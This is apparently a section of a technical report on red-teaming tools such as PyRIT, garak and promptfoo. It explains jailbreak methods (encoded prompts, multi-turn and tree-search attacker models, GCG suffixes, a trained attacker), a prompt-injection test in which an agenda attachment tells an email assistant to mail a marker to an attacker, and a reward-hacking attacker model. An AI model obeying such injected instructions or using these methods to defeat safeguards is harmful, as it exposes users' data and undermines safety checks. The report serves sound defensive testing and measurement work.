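The simplest way to get more attacks from a fixed set of prompts is to encode them. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". Base64, a common way of storing data as text, turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". PyRIT has converters for both, and others that turn text into Morse code, pictures made of typed characters, speech, or an image containing the text. A filter that searches typed text for forbidden words misses them in all these forms, and the model's safety training may have included few refusals of encoded requests.

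An encoding attack works only if the model can decode the message, so a more capable model can be easier to attack. In an early example from NVIDIA, an old GPT-3 variant failed only two kinds of encoding test, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model may have passed the other tests because it didn't understand the encodings. A tester can check for this by first asking the target to decode a harmless sentence. If it can't, passing the test for that encoding is little evidence that the model is safe.

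Encoding needs no attacker model and takes almost no compute per prompt, but combining converters quickly increases the number of calls to the target. With five converters, each prompt has 26 versions: one unchanged, five using a single converter, and 20 using an ordered pair of two different converters. For 100 prompts, sending each version ten times takes 26,000 calls. Most versions would fail for the same reasons, and the target's answers would not affect which version is sent next.

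### Letting a model write the next message

In a multi-turn attack, a second language model plays the attacker. It receives the objective, reads the target's last answer and writes the next message. Let $g$ be the objective, $m_t$ the message in turn $t$, $a_t$ the target's answer and $s_t$ the scorer's verdict. The attacker model $A$ produces

$$m_{t+1} = A(g, m_1, a_1, s_1, \ldots, m_t, a_t, s_t)$$

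The loop ends when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches its maximum number of turns. These attacks are adaptive, meaning that later messages depend on the target's earlier replies. In the bank example, the first message might be a direct request for the code. After a refusal, the attacker model might send an innocent question about how the chatbot works, then use the answer to write a narrower request.

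In some of these loops, the target chatbot keeps the conversation history, so the attacker model can build up to a request gradually. Crescendo, one of PyRIT's techniques, starts with harmless questions and builds on the target's answers. In other loops, the target treats each message as a new conversation and only the attacker model keeps the history, so each message is a separate attempt informed by the earlier ones. A tester can cause this by accident if the code that connects PyRIT to a web application opens a new session for every message. Crescendo then loses the build-up it depends on, but the scan still finishes without an error.

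Microsoft tried the second kind on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Its ten levels have increasingly strong defences. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. In one exchange, the attacker model needed only one message, which asked for the password in a spaced-out form. The scorer counted the answer as a success because it contained what looked like a password, but an invented word might also have passed. A player can check the password by entering it in the game. Microsoft presented the trial as a proof of concept. It shows that the loop works, but it is weak evidence about commercial chatbots because Gandalf is meant for practising this kind of attack.

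A person can also step in at two points, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. A tester can edit the attacker model's message before it goes out, to redirect a model that keeps repeating a failed idea, and can decide the final score, which is useful when the scorer is unreliable.

Multi-turn attacks cost more than the number of messages suggests. Each turn needs a call to the attacker model, one to the target and usually one to a scoring model. Many services also expect the whole conversation with each request, so turn $t$ sends $t$ messages and $t-1$ answers. Over ten turns, the target reads

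$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} (2t-1) = 100$$

pieces of text, compared with ten for ten separate prompts.

The attack success rate also means something different when an attack spans several messages. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations succeed, each on the fourth turn, and the other 70 run for ten turns. The rate is 30% per conversation but under 4% per message (30 of 820). Multi-turn tests usually count conversations, which is reasonable, but the resulting figure isn't comparable with a rate for single prompts.

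garak's prototype of this loop, the atkgen probe, uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which the developers trained further on attacks that had produced toxic answers. NVIDIA describes the probe as "mostly stateless", so it makes little use of earlier turns. It also looks only for toxic output. A current model that withstands atkgen has passed an easy test. NVIDIA's summary of the probe families describes no other probe as reacting to the target, but garak can print the full list for the installed version, and anyone who needs multi-turn or agent probes should check that list.

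### Searching more widely

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), another PyRIT technique, tries several lines of attack at once because a single conversation can get stuck. The attacker model writes a few variants of each promising message, and a second model discards those that are no longer relevant to the objective. The rest go to the target, and the best-scoring ones become the starting points for the next round.

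Suppose a round starts with five messages and the attacker model writes three variants of each. If the check discards a third of these 15 variants, the target receives ten. The round then takes 50 model calls: 15 to write the variants, 15 to check them, ten to the target and ten to score the answers. Only the ten calls to the target count towards the query budget. The other 40 go to other models, so the method suits attacks on a cloud service with a strict rate limit.

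With white-box access, gradients can guide the search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which PyRIT gained through a partnership with Stanford University, adds a suffix $s$ to a request $x$ and tries to make the target begin its answer with a chosen phrase $y$, such as one that agrees to help:

$$\min_s \; -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

The program uses the gradient to pick candidate token replacements in the suffix, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting suffix often looks like nonsense. A team can run this search on a model whose weights it holds on its own servers, but not on a service that returns only text. However, a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another, so testers can store it and send it to other models as a static attack.

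### Training the attacker

Both the conversation and the tree search use an existing attacker model without further training, but one can also be trained for the task. In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA published a method for this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. It is meant to cover goals that ordinary safety classifiers miss, such as getting a model to write malware or leak data. The researchers took the goals from garak but did not use its prompts, or its detectors during training.

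The process started with a goal described in ordinary language. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, used this description to write specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging answers. Combining the examples with the disguises produced 36,220 training instructions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to turn each instruction into an attack. A target answered the attack, and a judge model applied the rubric to the answer. The attacker received a reward of 1.0 for a success, 0 for a properly formatted failure and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack.

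The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attacks written for the same instruction. Each reward $r_i$ becomes a score relative to its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

With four attacks and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −0.2, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. The successful attack scores 1.7, the two ordinary failures −0.4 each and the unusable one −0.9. Training makes the model more likely to write attacks like the successful one and less likely to write attacks like the others. If all four fail in the same way, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is probably why detailed instructions help, since even the untrained model succeeded fairly often with them.

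The researchers tested the attacker models on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b-it, two fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives average attack success rates for the version that did best on the validation set.

| Goals | Evaluator | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Judge model with a rubric | 33.89% | 85% |
| New | garak's detectors | 20.87% | 29.35% |

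Security teams usually have their own goals, so the improvement on new goals is more useful to them, and it is much smaller. The fall from 85% to 29.35% has at least two causes, because both the goals and the evaluator changed. The untrained model's rate also fell, so some of the drop probably comes from harder goals or stricter detectors. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on new goals, but a different version had scored higher on the validation set, so a team with new goals would have had no reason to pick this one.

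Both the trained and the untrained model scored zero on some new goals. The large model had changed the goal so much while writing its examples that the attacks aimed at something the detector wasn't checking. Padmakumar and colleagues advise checking the descriptions carefully. In earlier experiments, they used a garak detector directly as the source of rewards. This led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward without achieving the goal. For example, a detector that searches for a certain phrase might reward an attack that merely asks the target to repeat it.

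Training also made the successful attacks slightly less varied on average. This makes it harder to find different weaknesses, because a hundred versions of one attack may all expose the same one. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs but made others collapse.

Each method needs more than the one before it, and the published measurements are hard to compare because the targets and evaluators differ.

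| Method | What it needs besides the target | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Static prompts and encodings | A stored set and an evaluator | ChatGPT failed more of garak's encoding tests than an older model |
| Search guided by a model | An attacker model, a scorer and a record of the conversation | PyRIT with GPT-4o obtained the passwords for four of Gandalf's ten levels |
| Trained attacker | Hardware for training, a judge model and a target that can answer tens of thousands of attacks | Success on new goals rose from 20.87% to 29.35% |

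One pass through the training set needs at least 36,220 answers from the target, and several times that if the attacker generates a group of attacks for each instruction. The researchers got their best results on training goals after three passes. Few teams would want to pay a cloud provider for that many calls or risk a blocked account. They could train the attacker against a downloaded model and then use it on the cloud service, but the attacks may not transfer. On training goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, though this difference did not appear on new goals.

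### When the attack arrives in a document

An agent that follows an injected prompt can take a harmful action, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, whereas a chatbot can only give a bad answer. A test of an agent therefore has to put the attack in content the agent reads and check whether the agent carries it out.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its e-mail assistant obeys instructions hidden in attachments. The tester sets up a copy of the assistant on a closed network with two mailboxes, one for the assistant's user and one for an imaginary attacker. The tester adds one line to an ordinary meeting agenda, an instruction to send the marker string KESTREL-5512 to the attacker's mailbox, and e-mails the agenda to the user's mailbox as an attachment. Then, as the user, the tester asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail, without mentioning the marker.

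The assistant's reply is a poor guide to what happened next:

| What the assistant does | Verdict from the reply alone | Verdict from the tool and mail logs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the agenda and sends the marker without mentioning it | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
| Sends nothing, but quotes the suspicious line to warn the user | Attack succeeded, if the evaluator searches for the marker | Attack failed |
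| Claims to have sent the marker, but never calls the mail tool | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
| Never opens the attachment | Attack failed | Not a valid attempt |

To score the test, the tool has to observe three events: the assistant opening the document, the call to the mail tool with its recipient and text, and the message arriving in the second mailbox. Suppose the tester runs the test 20 times. The assistant opens the document in 16 runs and tries to send the marker in five of them. An approval step stops two of the messages, so three arrive. The whole system failed in 3 of the 16 valid runs (19%), but the model followed the hidden instruction in 5 (31%). The company needs both figures, and the second matters most if it plans to remove the approval step.

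Each run should have a new marker, so that a delayed message doesn't count towards the wrong run. Between runs, the tester also has to empty the mailboxes and clear the assistant's memory. Some runs should use the same agenda without the extra line, to check that the marker doesn't appear for another reason. The closed network keeps the test harmless if the assistant does something unexpected.

PyRIT can deliver attacks of this kind because its targets don't have to be models. Microsoft mentions sending an attack by e-mail or adding it to a web page that a model may read. The tester can write a custom scorer that checks the second mailbox. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT handles agent attacks. Microsoft has also extended its PyRIT-based hosted service to agents.

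garak's detectors examine what the target returns, so the tester has to include a record of the assistant's actions in that output. garak can connect to any web address that returns plain text or JSON. A wrapper could therefore return the assistant's reply together with its tool log, and a custom detector could search the log. Some harmful actions are visible in the reply without a log. For example, a reply might include an image whose web address contains private data from the conversation. When the application displays the reply, it requests the image and sends the data to the attacker's server. garak has a family of probes for cross-site attacks, including leaks of private data.

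### Tests written from a description

A general set of attacks can't test rules specific to one application, so Promptfoo and Giskard generate tests from a description of the application. For a travel company's assistant, the description might read: "Helps customers change bookings. Can refund up to £200, and only to the customer who is logged in." A language model could use this to write a test in which a customer asks for £150 twice, or asks for a refund on a colleague's booking. Neither request looks offensive, so an ordinary safety classifier would pass both. The evaluator also needs the description, because the same £150 refund can be correct for one customer and wrong for another.

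The quality of the tests depends on the description. If the tester forgets to mention that the assistant can also cancel flights, the generated tests may never try to cancel one. The tests may also distort the description, as Padmakumar and colleagues' large model distorted goals that started as plain descriptions. It is worth reading a sample of the generated tests before running thousands of them.

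Promptfoo keeps test cases and connections in a structured configuration file, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). A team can store this file with the application's code and run the same tests after every change. The paper proposes an agent in Dreadnode's software that takes an objective in ordinary language, assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. This would save a lot of configuration, but the tester would have to check the agent's choices as well as the target's answers.

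### Promptfoo under OpenAI

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo puts the tool's independence in question. When it announced the purchase, OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running agents in companies. In June 2026 it was also winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommending promptfoo to Evals users. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that tests its own models, its competitors' models and some of the agents that will run on Frontier.

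*Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promises to continue the open-source project and to support "a diverse range of providers and models". The MIT licence partly secures the first promise, because anyone can inspect the published code or continue it as a separate project. It doesn't oblige OpenAI to add new attacks quickly, maintain connections to competitors' models, or choose default settings that expose the most weaknesses in its own models. None of this suggests that OpenAI has weakened the tool. Microsoft has a similar conflict of interest, since it maintains PyRIT and also publishes language models.

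For a team testing its own application, the change of ownership probably matters little, as long as the team knows which model writes the tests and which grades the answers. It matters more when someone uses promptfoo results to show that an OpenAI model is safer than a competitor's. The testers should then fix the version and settings in advance, use a grading model from a third company, and run the same goals through garak or PyRIT. A person should read the answers on which the tools disagree.

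## What a test result can and cannot prove

A single successful attack proves that a target has a weakness, but failed attacks cannot prove that it has none, however many are run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry because an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack works. A team whose scan finds no weakness therefore needs to know how much evidence of security the failed attacks provide.

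### What a success shows

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one use of red teaming as an "existence proof", which produces an example of something the system should not do. The example holds for the conditions of the test, including the model's version, instructions and temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. If PyRIT gets the code BLUE-HERON-42 out of the bank's test chatbot, the bank knows that this copy can leak its instructions. The live chatbot might have an output filter that catches the code, so the bank has to repeat the attack there to find out whether it leaks too.

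A reported success can also be meaningless because the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a well-known jailbreak study, all intended to violate providers' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about politics, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A scan using these prompts would count answers to the acceptable ones as successful attacks, even though the model did nothing wrong by answering.

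### What a clean run shows

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 2%, a run of 300 failures would have a probability of about 0.2%, so 2% is hard to believe. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

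$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives a limit of 3.6% for no success in 100 draws, where the rule gives 3%. The higher figure matches a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper limit instead of 5%.

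One per cent sounds small, but attackers can retry. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attacker who makes 500 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%, of succeeding at least once. So a scan of 300 attempts can find no successful attack even though such an attacker is almost certain to get through. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 500 attempts, the success rate per attempt, $p$, would have to be about 0.01%, and showing that takes about 29,000 clean attempts. A cloud provider can limit how often an attacker tries, but no such limit applies to an attacker who owns the device that runs the model.

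Sending the same prompt repeatedly can work almost as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model. The original study had reported that 31% of them worked when sent once. When the researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt at a high temperature, 83% of the prompts worked at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different evaluators, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

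### Where independence fails

Thirty prompts sent ten times each also make 300 attempts, but they are worth less than 300 different prompts. If a prompt fails the first time because the model recognises the request, it will probably fail the other nine times too. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes in this form:

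$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of attempts per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten attempts per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 attempts then count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. With $\rho = 1$, the limit is 10%. The loss can be large in practice. On real tests of language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found standard errors more than three times as large after accounting for related questions. A standard error three times as large means the data are equivalent to only a ninth as many independent questions.

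The tester cannot estimate $\rho$ from a run with no successful attacks, because every result is the same. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for comparing language models, accounts for related answers by resampling whole groups of them, but resampling a run without successes only produces more runs without successes. The cautious choice is to set $n$ to the number of different prompts. If the prompts are all variations on one template, even that number is too high.

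Goals also differ in difficulty, which makes an average success rate a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. Two targets could both have an average rate of 1%:

| Success chance per attempt | Average rate | Goals reached within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | About 99% |
| 100% for one goal in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% |

Real targets fall between these. *Depth, Not Breadth* found one group of goals that succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others that rarely did. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance across many problems can shrink much more slowly. The 99% figure therefore applies to a goal with a 1% success rate, and a tester should calculate the figure separately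 for each goal.

The most serious limitation is that the 3/n bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the much larger number of queries a deployed model receives, and its method requires the test queries to resemble the later ones. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who can look up garak's prompts and try something else. The 1% limit therefore doesn't apply to the best attack someone could devise.

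### When the evaluator is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says to ask two questions when a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, namely how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. For a scan, the second question is about the evaluator's errors. The evaluator's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures.

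Take 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 5%, and an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9:

| | Attempts | Flagged as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 40 |
| Failed attacks | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

The tool reports 13.5%, and 95 of the 135 flagged answers are false alarms. In general, if $\pi$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the tool on average reports

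$$r = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers:

$$\pi = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.135 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.035}{0.7} = 5\%$$

This evaluator overstates any true rate below a third and understates any rate above it. Low rates are distorted most, because nearly all the attempts are then failures, and the evaluator can mistake any of them for a success. Better evaluators have this problem too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model that compared peer reviewers' criticisms had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for those error rates leaves a reported 20% at 20% but lowers a reported 5% to about 2%.

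To use the formula, someone has to measure the evaluator's errors by labelling answers by hand, and the uncertainty in those measurements carries over to the result. Suppose people label 100 real successes and 100 failures and find exactly the error rates above. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% interval for the true rate of roughly 0 to 12.5%, which is too wide to be of much use. With 1,000 labelled failures instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 1% to 9%. Labelling a large sample of failed attacks is therefore a better use of a team's time here than reviewing the answers that a tool flags, as teams naturally do. A weak evaluator also increases the uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with $1/(s+c-1)^2$. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 in the example, this factor would make the variance from the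 same number of attempts about twelve times as large. The reported rate would also rise from 13.5% to 41%, which would roughly double the variance again, for a total increase of about 25-fold.

Missed successes also weaken the 3/n bound. If the evaluator flags only a share $s$ of real successes (its sensitivity), a run with no flags gives an upper limit of about $3/(sn)$. For 300 attempts, that is 1.25% at a sensitivity of 0.8 and 5% at 0.2. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the run gives no upper limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about automated judges of customer-service conversations. The next section covers measured error rates, which matter even for scans that found nothing.

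Comparisons between targets need a further check, because an evaluator may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The evaluator is right 80% of the time on each, but it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successes on the second. It therefore reports 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, and a buyer would choose the second even though both are equally vulnerable.

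### Attacks that fail because they are weak

Even with a perfect evaluator, a test can miss a vulnerability if the attack is too weak for the target. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before the model classifies the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. In this situation, known as gradient masking, the attack fails even though pictures that fool the model may be just as close to the original as before.

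Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used steps like rounding, some added randomness so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time, and some ran such long chains of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

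The researchers developed a workaround for each. To get past rounding, they ran the real defence to get the output, but calculated the gradient as though the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. To get past randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while keeping changes to the pictures within the limits each defence was supposed to withstand. Four of the seven models had 0% accuracy under attack. A model trained on attacked pictures, a defence that doesn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

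Anyone with white-box access can look for signs of masking with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A black-box attack, such as HopSkipJump, does better than a gradient attack.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Even unlimited changes don't reach 100% success.

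The last sign is the easiest to check, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. Failing a check suggests masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five and still owe its apparent strength to masking.

Researchers responded to results like these by adapting attacks to each defence, though often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own analysis. That would limit every tool in this report, but it is probably too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents A³, a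 tool that searches through combinations of known techniques. In tests on 24 defended models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more misclassified inputs than AutoAttack, the standard suite, on ten and did about as well on the rest. However, people had developed those techniques against earlier defences, so a person would still need to analyse a defence that blocks attacks in a new way. Adaptive attacks have also broken published defences for language models.

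Counterfit and ART usually start an attack with default settings, which developers chose for older targets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, says that testing with an attack's default settings is insufficient, even if the attack is state of the art.

Bugs can also weaken an attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, fixed errors in how existing tools divide text into tokens and format conversations. The fixes raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, model and prompts. It is sensible to run every attack first on a target known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there, its failure on the real target is not evidence that the real target is secure.

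### Changes with no real counterpart

Some attacks work on the numbers a model receives but can't be carried out with real objects. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the question that Rhode raised about Counterfit. The problem space contains real objects, such as apps, documents or road signs. A function $\varphi$ turns each object $z$ into a list of numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$, and these lists make up the feature space. An attack on the numbers finds an $x'$ that the model misclassifies. The attacker then needs an object $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x'$, but such an object may not exist.

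Suppose a malware detector records whether an app can send text messages. An attack that edits the detector's input values might fool it by changing this value from 1 to 0. But if the malware makes money by texting premium-rate numbers, an app that can't send texts is harmless, so a scan would report the attack as successful even though no criminal could use it.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a usable attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must still do its job, the change must survive any processing before it reaches the model, and the result must look plausible to a person. One change can also cause others. An app that borrows code from another app also brings in everything that code needs, which alters other model inputs that the attacker didn't choose to change.

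These constraints make attacks harder but don't prevent them. The researchers automatically transplanted pieces of working software into malware, using a collection of 170,000 Android apps. The altered apps evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. The researchers also found that limiting the size of the change matters less for software than for pictures, because an app can carry a lot of extra code without anyone noticing. A scan that changes only the numbers the detector receives can therefore report successes that no app could reproduce and miss attacks that make large changes.

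An attack on a language model may work in a test yet be impossible for an ordinary user to send. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a sequence of tokens, but a user can send only text, which the service divides into tokens itself. If the search puts a token for "ing" after one for "walk", the service may read "walking" as a single token, and the attack is lost. *AdversariaLLM* checks whole conversations for token sequences that no text can produce. In 3,000 runs, it caught 2% more such sequences than existing tools had, and these appeared in 94% of the runs. A team that tests a downloaded model by passing it tokens directly should convert each successful attack to text and send it again.

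### What a certificate guarantees

A test searches for inputs that fool a model, while a certificate proves that none exist within a stated distance of a given input. The main way to certify large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method replaces the classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify a picture $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of $x$, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common label.

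Let $\sigma$ be the noise level, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same label for every picture closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16. The proof works because noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap so much that the label probabilities can't change quickly from one to the other. It assumes nothing about $f$, so it covers every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented.

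Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, with the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, then $p_A$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. Here the assumptions really do hold, because the tester draws the noise and can make every draw independent. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and a risk of 0.1%. Their results on ImageNet include these:

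| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. HopSkipJump's median change after 20,000 calls was 0.84, which is within the radius of 1.0. The certificate would rule out a successful attack of that size, but only for 37% of the pictures. More noise gives larger radii but makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

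A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. If a certificate covers 49% of pictures at some radius and the best attack fails on 60%, the model's true robustness at that radius is between 49% and 60%.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, so the organisation has to use that version in its product. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds on a graphics card, which could be too slow for a small camera. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still called smoothing the strongest certification method and named computing time as its main weakness. The guarantee also does not extend past the radius. A person would barely notice a picture being turned by a few degrees, but the turn changes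 many pixels and can easily move the picture outside the radius.

Prompts don't fit this scheme because tokens are entries in a list, and adding Gaussian noise to them has no clear meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. There is also no natural limit on distance, because an attacker can rewrite the entire prompt. One substitute, SmoothLLM, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the answers, but its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that success rates decline gradually, and proposes a weaker, probabilistic guarantee based on measured attacks. Other methods hide random words, but according to *CluCERT* (2025), the resulting certificates are ineffective against attacks that rephrase a text and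 keep its meaning.

A certificate also covers only the classifier, and only one input at a time. An image model with a perfect certificate can still run on a server that lets an intruder replace its weights file, and an e-mail assistant can follow a malicious instruction in an attachment.

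## Experiments on whether scanners recognise a successful attack

To find out how often an evaluator is wrong, someone has to read the target's answers and decide independently which attacks worked. Researchers at Fujitsu did this by hand in 2024. Two of them worked on a larger study in 2026, in which a language model did most of the reading. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, from 2024, argues that jailbreak developers often report near-perfect success rates that are substantially exaggerated, because each developer has to invent an evaluation. Security teams that use scanners don't have to invent their own, but they depend on evaluators whose error rates they seldom know.

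### The first comparison of scanners

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) report what they believe is the first hands-on comparison of such tools. They tested garak 0.9.0.14, Giskard 2.14.4, a development version of PyRIT 0.2.2, and CyberSecEval, Meta's test suite for models that write code. All four have changed a great deal since. The researchers sent about 5,000 prompts to Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, and used each scanner to evaluate the answers. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and answers by hand to estimate a margin of error for each success rate. The table shows some of the results, including the largest margin.

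| Scanner | Attacks | Prompts | Target | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreaks | 802 | Command R | 73% | 17.2 points |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | Command R | 23% | 26.4 points |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | Llama 3 8B | 9% | 22.7 points |
| Giskard | Jailbreaks | 90 | Llama 3 8B | 10% | 12.6 points |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | GPT-4o | 19.5% | 19.8 points |

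The margin is larger than the rate in four of these five rows. On CyberSecEval's figures, GPT-4o might have produced harmful or insecure code for anywhere from almost none to nearly 40% of the prompts.

The second row is the worst case, with a margin of 26.4 points, which Brokman and colleagues equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The labels for this category came from 90 prompts from two attacks, Goodside and Misleading, but the paper's overview lists a different attack, Continuation, as garak's entry in the category. The 2026 study found that garak's evaluator for Misleading was nearly always wrong, while its evaluator for Continuation was rarely disputed. The 37% may therefore reflect one bad evaluator more than the error rate across the 2,852 prompts.

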